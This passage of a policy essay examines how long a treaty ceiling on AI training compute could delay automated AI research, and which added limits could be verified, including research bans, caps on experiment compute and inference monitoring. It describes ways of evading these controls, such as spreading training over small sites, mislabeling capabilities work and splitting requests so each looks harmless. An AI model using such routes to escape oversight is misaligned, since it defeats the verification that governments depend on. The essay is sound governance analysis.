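The main reason for the gap is that Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, which they can do by distillation. In one early case described by Epoch AI, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Newer models may also have had more practice on the benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference.

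Developers under a ceiling could use distillation to catch up with the strongest models that already exist. But if no automated researcher existed when the treaty took effect, they would have nothing to distil one from. The catch-up rate therefore suggests how soon a small cluster could match today's models, but going beyond them would probably take longer than that rate implies.

All these figures are averages. An invention like the Transformer can bring years of progress at once, and inspectors would have little warning of it. Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. At the ordinary rate of threefold a year, a 45.7-fold gain would take about three and a half years.

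### Sixteen chips against the largest known run

The sixteen H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored deliver about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at half their peak speed. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used 2,000 times as much. The table shows how long better methods would take to close that gap and to use up a tenfold safety margin under the ceiling itself.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Tenfold margin | 2,000-fold gap |
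|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5.7 years | 19 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 9× (double the pace) | 1.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |

The 2,000-fold gap is measured from Grok 4's release in July 2025. If the gap shrinks threefold a year, sixteen chips would be enough to match Grok 4 from mid-2032, or from about May 2027 if it shrinks sixtyfold a year. The training run would then take another year.

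Grok 4 is not an automated researcher. If training one with the same methods would have taken ten times as much compute, the times in the middle column must be added to those on the right. The calculation also assumes that whoever runs the cluster knows the best methods, including those that companies keep secret, and that the model fits in the memory of sixteen chips during training. Above all, it assumes that methods keep improving as fast for small runs as they have for large ones.

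### Do better methods help small runs?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies over about a decade. They replaced the newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones. Together, the improvements they tested made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so combining published improvements this way exaggerates progress. Even after they allowed for better data and other changes they did not test, the total was less than 100-fold.

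They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was about 8-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the trend to runs of about 10^22 FLOP gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

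Much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries could therefore be two discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. If so, a ceiling would slow algorithmic progress, because training runs would stop growing and progress would have to come from new discoveries. Gundlach's follow-up paper, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at a fixed model size and amount of data at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the 2,000-fold gap would take 16 years.

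There are good reasons not to rely on this. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and that the results depend on extending the trend across at least five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data or in the later stages of training. A run of 10^24 FLOP, though small compared with today's largest, is already big enough to get most of the benefit of the Transformer, so the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found in tiny models may not apply to it.

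Direct comparisons at small scale show faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but scores much higher on a standard exam-style test. From this, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. This comparison is especially useful because sixteen H100s could do a run of that size in about 15 months. However, OpenAI may have distilled the newer model from a larger one, so the comparison may overstate the gain from better methods alone.

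A range of 2- to 5-fold seems most believable for small runs so far. It would let sixteen chips match Grok 4 between 5 and 11 years after its release.

### Can researchers find new methods without large experiments?

A ceiling and a limit on chips would slow useful discoveries if those discoveries require large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the experiments of the papers that introduced 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, or of the compute that trained GPT-2. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can deliver in less than an hour and a half.

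Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his method counts every innovation equally, whether it is a minor adjustment or the Transformer, so losing half of the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress. His figures also leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea works in large models.

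Experiments are also getting bigger. The compute behind each innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that took almost none. If this continues to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, combined with limits on chips, would then start to hinder such experiments.

However, some of those experiments are large only because the final models are. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large. Under a ceiling, nobody would need a method that works at 10^26 FLOP. Developers would only have to test their ideas at 10^24 FLOP, which would be legal with the inspectors' approval.

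### How much would AI agents add?

AI agents are already good at improving small training runs, but their gains can shrink quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agent found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors were still finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agent's results come from a single run, but they fit other evidence that agents lack research taste.

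If agents can make only the easy improvements, each new model brings a burst of progress, and then people have to find the next research direction. A ceiling would make those bursts smaller, because permitted models would improve more slowly than frontier models do now.

People with good ideas can get much more done when agents carry out the experiments. OpenAI's coding agent helped with some of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure doesn't measure how many useful discoveries the models made, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have used so much scarce compute on them if they were no help.

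A ceiling could even make AI research easier to automate, because it would limit researchers to smaller training runs. Small runs are cheap, finish quickly and produce a score, and agents do best under those conditions. An agent can try a thousand ideas on small models, while a mistake in a run of 10^26 FLOP could cost about $100 million. Research taste would matter less if researchers could afford to test most of their ideas.

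Limits on chips would counteract this by reducing the compute available for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting that compute to a fifth would cancel nearly all the extra progress from researchers working four times as fast. Partly automated research therefore doesn't have to wear the ceiling away faster than human research would, but a treaty that limited only the size of training runs would do nothing to stop it from doing so.

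### Months, years or decades

How long a ceiling lasts depends more on the underlying rate of algorithmic progress than on how much AI speeds it up. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the times in the table halve. They are ten times shorter when the underlying rate is 60-fold a year than when it is 1.5-fold.

A ceiling alone would delay automated research by only months if governments set it just below the compute needed. If the ceiling were a third of that compute and efficiency improved ninefold a year, the delay would be six months. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. That view is too pessimistic if the ceiling is set far below the threshold, but it could easily be right if governments wait until companies are close to it.

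If the margin between the ceiling and the threshold were around a hundredfold and efficiency improved between 3- and 10-fold a year, legal training runs would reach the threshold after two to four years. This looks like the most likely outcome for a ceiling that governments set well in advance, given the measured rates and the help AI already provides.

A ceiling could last decades only if progress in small runs were no faster than about 1.5-fold a year and permitted models added very little to it. One reader in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's Plan A thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make such slow progress plausible. But at 1.5-fold a year, even a hundredfold margin would last only 11 years, and one more invention as important as the Transformer would shorten that by almost five years.

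## What else would a treaty have to limit?

Even a ceiling that governments set well in advance would probably hold back automated AI research for only two to four years. To delay it longer, a treaty would have to keep lowering the ceiling or limit something besides training. Like the ceiling, any added limit must prevent automated research or at least slow it considerably, and rival governments must be able to check each other's compliance.

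### A ceiling that falls every year

Governments could lower the ceiling as fast as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Legal models would stay about as capable as before, and inspectors would need no new equipment to apply the lower ceiling.

Writing a schedule of reductions into the treaty would also avoid a weakness in the MIRI draft, which lets the United States or China veto any reduction. The ceiling would then fall unless both countries agreed to stop it.

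Negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress. If they assumed threefold a year and it turned out to be tenfold, a legal training run after three years would be equivalent to one using 37 times as much compute as they had intended to allow. Tests of new models could correct the schedule, but only after the error had shown up.

Small clusters are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks as fast as the compute needed for a dangerous model. If that compute falls threefold a year, a limit of sixteen H100s would drop below a single chip in about two and a half years. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take about 14 months. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

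A state could also cheat before then by spreading one large training run over many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce, though a competent adversary might be able to disguise it. A falling ceiling therefore needs another measure to slow the improvement in methods.

### Banning the research

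Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify, but would allow work on AI for a single safe purpose.

To verify a research ban, governments would keep track of researchers, interview them about their work and encourage whistleblowers. A brief from the United Nations (2025) lists legal protection for whistleblowers among the ways to verify what AI developers say about themselves. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres and can question them, as inspectors already do in banks and nuclear power plants.

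The MIRI draft's list of approved training methods provides a second check, because an unlisted method in a monitored run is evidence of forbidden research. The list also makes secret discoveries less valuable, because nobody could use them openly in a run of any size.

Interviews and inspections need no new technology, but nobody has settled what the ban should cover. If most algorithmic progress comes from better data, which Epoch AI considers possible, a ban on new algorithms would miss most of it. Extending the ban to data would be difficult, because writing practice problems for a model looks much like writing them for a school.

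A state that wanted to cheat could move its researchers into a classified programme and cite national security to keep inspectors out. As Barnett notes, even an honest state would struggle to convince its rivals that it had no such programme. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties of verifying any AI agreement. Researchers might also move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

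Many scientists would object to the ban even if it worked, because they expect to be free to investigate and publish. The ban could also hold back medical research, since the methods that improve a chatbot can improve medical research tools too. And a government that tracks thousands of researchers to enforce the ban could use the same powers against its critics.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that AI improves through both computing power and methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They point out that the US government already restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom than the treaty.

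This reply is persuasive if the goal is a halt lasting decades, but a low ceiling might be enough for a delay of a few years, without any restrictions on science. The comparison with nuclear research is also limited, because government laboratories did most of the work on nuclear weapons, whereas universities and companies all over the world study AI. Scher and colleagues hope for a narrow ban but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". A ban that broad would probably affect many people who have no interest in building superintelligence.

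### Limiting experiments

If extra experiment compute accounts for as much of Anthropic's speed-up as Tadepalli calculates, a treaty could slow research by limiting that compute. Such a limit should be easier to verify than a ban on ideas, because experiments run on physical machines.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company cap the share of its computing power that goes into making AI more capable, including experiments, data generation, training, and the AI agents that help with any of these. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its compute this way and 19% to serve customers changes to using 19% to improve AI and 51% to serve customers. The company doesn't have to switch off any chips and has more to sell, which should make the limit easier to accept than a halt.

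They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more lasting agreement in place.

A cap that cut experiment compute from 64% of the total to 15% would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress by Greenblatt's formula, and it would slow progress further by restricting the agents that help researchers. But a company with 4.3 times as many chips could do as much research under the cap as it did before, so a treaty would need to limit the amount of research compute rather than its share of the total.

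To make the cap verifiable, companies would log every job on their chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and which code and data it used. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. Each company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check them. The same logs could show whether a company was observing a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes.

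Anthropic's published snapshot of its own compute use is a small step in this direction, but the United Nations brief warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic system could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

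A company could run experiments on chips that don't appear in its accounts, or describe work on capabilities as something else. Auditors would find mislabeled work especially hard to judge, since alignment and capabilities research use many of the same experiments. Auditing would also be much harder if a government helped its companies cheat.

Two rival states might prefer a cruder rule that allows research only at certain sites and limits the number of chips there. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips immediately and install cameras to make sure none left. Chips at all other sites would only run finished models. But if those chips were in groups of 128, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for preventing secret training, one group of H100s could still complete an experiment of 10^22 FLOP in about a day. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were computing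 as well as where they were.

### Monitoring inference

According to Barnett, inspectors could monitor inference by looking for forbidden work, such as AI research, or by confirming that chips run only approved models.

Confirming which model is running is easier and more private than checking what it is used for, because trusted machines can confirm the model by repeating a small sample of the computation. This check prevents automated research as long as every approved model is bad at research. Once the approved list includes a model that can run experiments, the inspector also needs to know whether its operator is using it to develop another AI model or for other work, such as engineering.

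Enforcing a limit on the use of AI for AI research requires looking at what people ask the model to do. IFP describes a trusted AI inspector that would read the sensitive records, report only whether someone has broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and it would have to recognise AI research. That could be difficult, because code that speeds up a calculation may be equally useful to a bank and an AI company. A state could also split a research project into requests that each look harmless.

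Other methods under development include devices that use a data centre's power consumption to work out what kind of job it is running, and secure mechanisms inside the chips. The chip mechanisms could build on security features that Nvidia already sells, but Scher and colleagues warn that owners of existing chips could refuse to install the necessary software.

IFP considers none of these methods mature. By optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on technical verification of AI, and most of the promising technologies have no working prototype. Equipment is one obstacle, since a full rack of advanced AI hardware can cost over $3 million. IFP proposes a contest in which teams agree to mock treaties and win prizes for breaking them undetected, or for proving that another team has broken one. This would be a useful test because a treaty between rivals needs methods that work even when operators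 try to cheat.

If governments wanted a reliable agreement now, IFP expects that they would have to use intrusive inspections or shut down data centres.

### Opening the research to everyone

Plan A requires openness so that other people can spot a dangerous advance early. Ajeya Cotra supports the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Anyone could read the training code and run the same experiments as a company's own researchers. Rival companies' researchers would be especially useful critics, because they understand the work and have a reason to report a competitor.

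Cotra describes how much harder evaluation is today. For a report METR published in May, its evaluators had to show how each question related to the risk of misaligned AI. They could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the information.

Openness would warn governments about automated research without preventing it. Somebody would still have to ban a dangerous method, and by then everyone would know how it worked. Openness is therefore a poor match for a research ban, which is meant to keep new methods from being discovered or spreading, but it suits a treaty that permits supervised research.

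A rival could compare a company's published experiments with the number of chips at its declared sites and ask about any chips the experiments didn't account for. But the operators of a secret site would publish nothing and could use everyone else's discoveries.

Companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. The main difficulty is that auditors can't judge how close a company is to automating its research without knowing which methods are working, and those are the secrets a rival would most like to copy. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, was heavily redacted.

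Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. This could show whether outsiders can learn enough without the company publishing everything. A foreign government would probably still want to send people it chose itself.

### Is training compute the wrong thing to limit?

A ceiling that needs so many additions may limit the wrong quantity. Critics of training compute as a measure point out that capability also comes from inference and better methods, which can partly make up for a smaller training run. A ceiling also doesn't limit the work before the final run, which Denain and Wu found takes up most of the spending on research compute.

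An alternative to deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models, could be an even bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think such alternatives would probably need far less compute, and they admit that the agreement they propose might not survive if one succeeded.

Defenders of the ceiling reply that training compute is still the easiest part of AI development to see. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations. AI Frontiers compares secretly training a model in an inspected data centre to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing. Barnett adds that if a model needed a lot of inference compute to become dangerous, perhaps only large clusters could provide it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

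This defence applies to chips, whatever they are used for. A camera can show that a building contains 50,000 of them, but not whether they are being used to train a model, test ideas or answer customers' questions. Being able to see the chips would therefore support a limit on research chips almost as well as a limit on training. A training ceiling adds a rule that applies before the dangerous model exists, using a number the developer can calculate in advance. The critics are right that a training ceiling can't work for long on its own, but none of the other limits would be easier for a rival to check.

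### Before and after the line

The best combination depends on whether anyone has already trained a model that can do a substantial part of AI research:

| Measure | Before substantial automation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling ceiling | Keeps the first such model from being trained | Blocks stronger models, but existing ones can keep doing research |
| Research ban | Slows new methods; inspectors can question people | Gets weaker as AI replaces the people |
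| Limit on experiment compute | Adds a margin in case progress is faster than expected | Essential, and has to cover the chips that run AI researchers |
| Inference monitoring | A list of approved models is enough | Has to detect research, and cover small clusters too |
| Full openness | Undermines a research ban | Gives early warning, but also helps secret projects |

Until AI research is substantially automated, a falling ceiling and a research ban complement each other. The ban slows the progress that would otherwise force the ceiling down to levels too low to monitor, and the ceiling makes it illegal to train an AI system that could get around the ban. Rivals could check compliance with both mainly through inspectors, interviews and chip counts, which are available now. A limit on experiment compute would be a sensible addition, because it would still slow research if the ban was badly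 drafted or somebody ignored it.

Once a model has passed the threshold, governments would need to guard its weights, limit all the chips used for research and monitor inference wherever the model could run. Much of the technology for this is still experimental, and a stolen copy on a hidden cluster would escape all these controls. They could still greatly slow automated research at large companies. Interviews and whistleblowers would also remain useful as long as people still have to choose the research questions.

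Today's best models already speed up AI research, so a treaty signed now would have to lower the ceiling on training compute, restrict research, and limit how many chips companies could use to run existing models as researchers. Inspectors could start by checking the large data centres.
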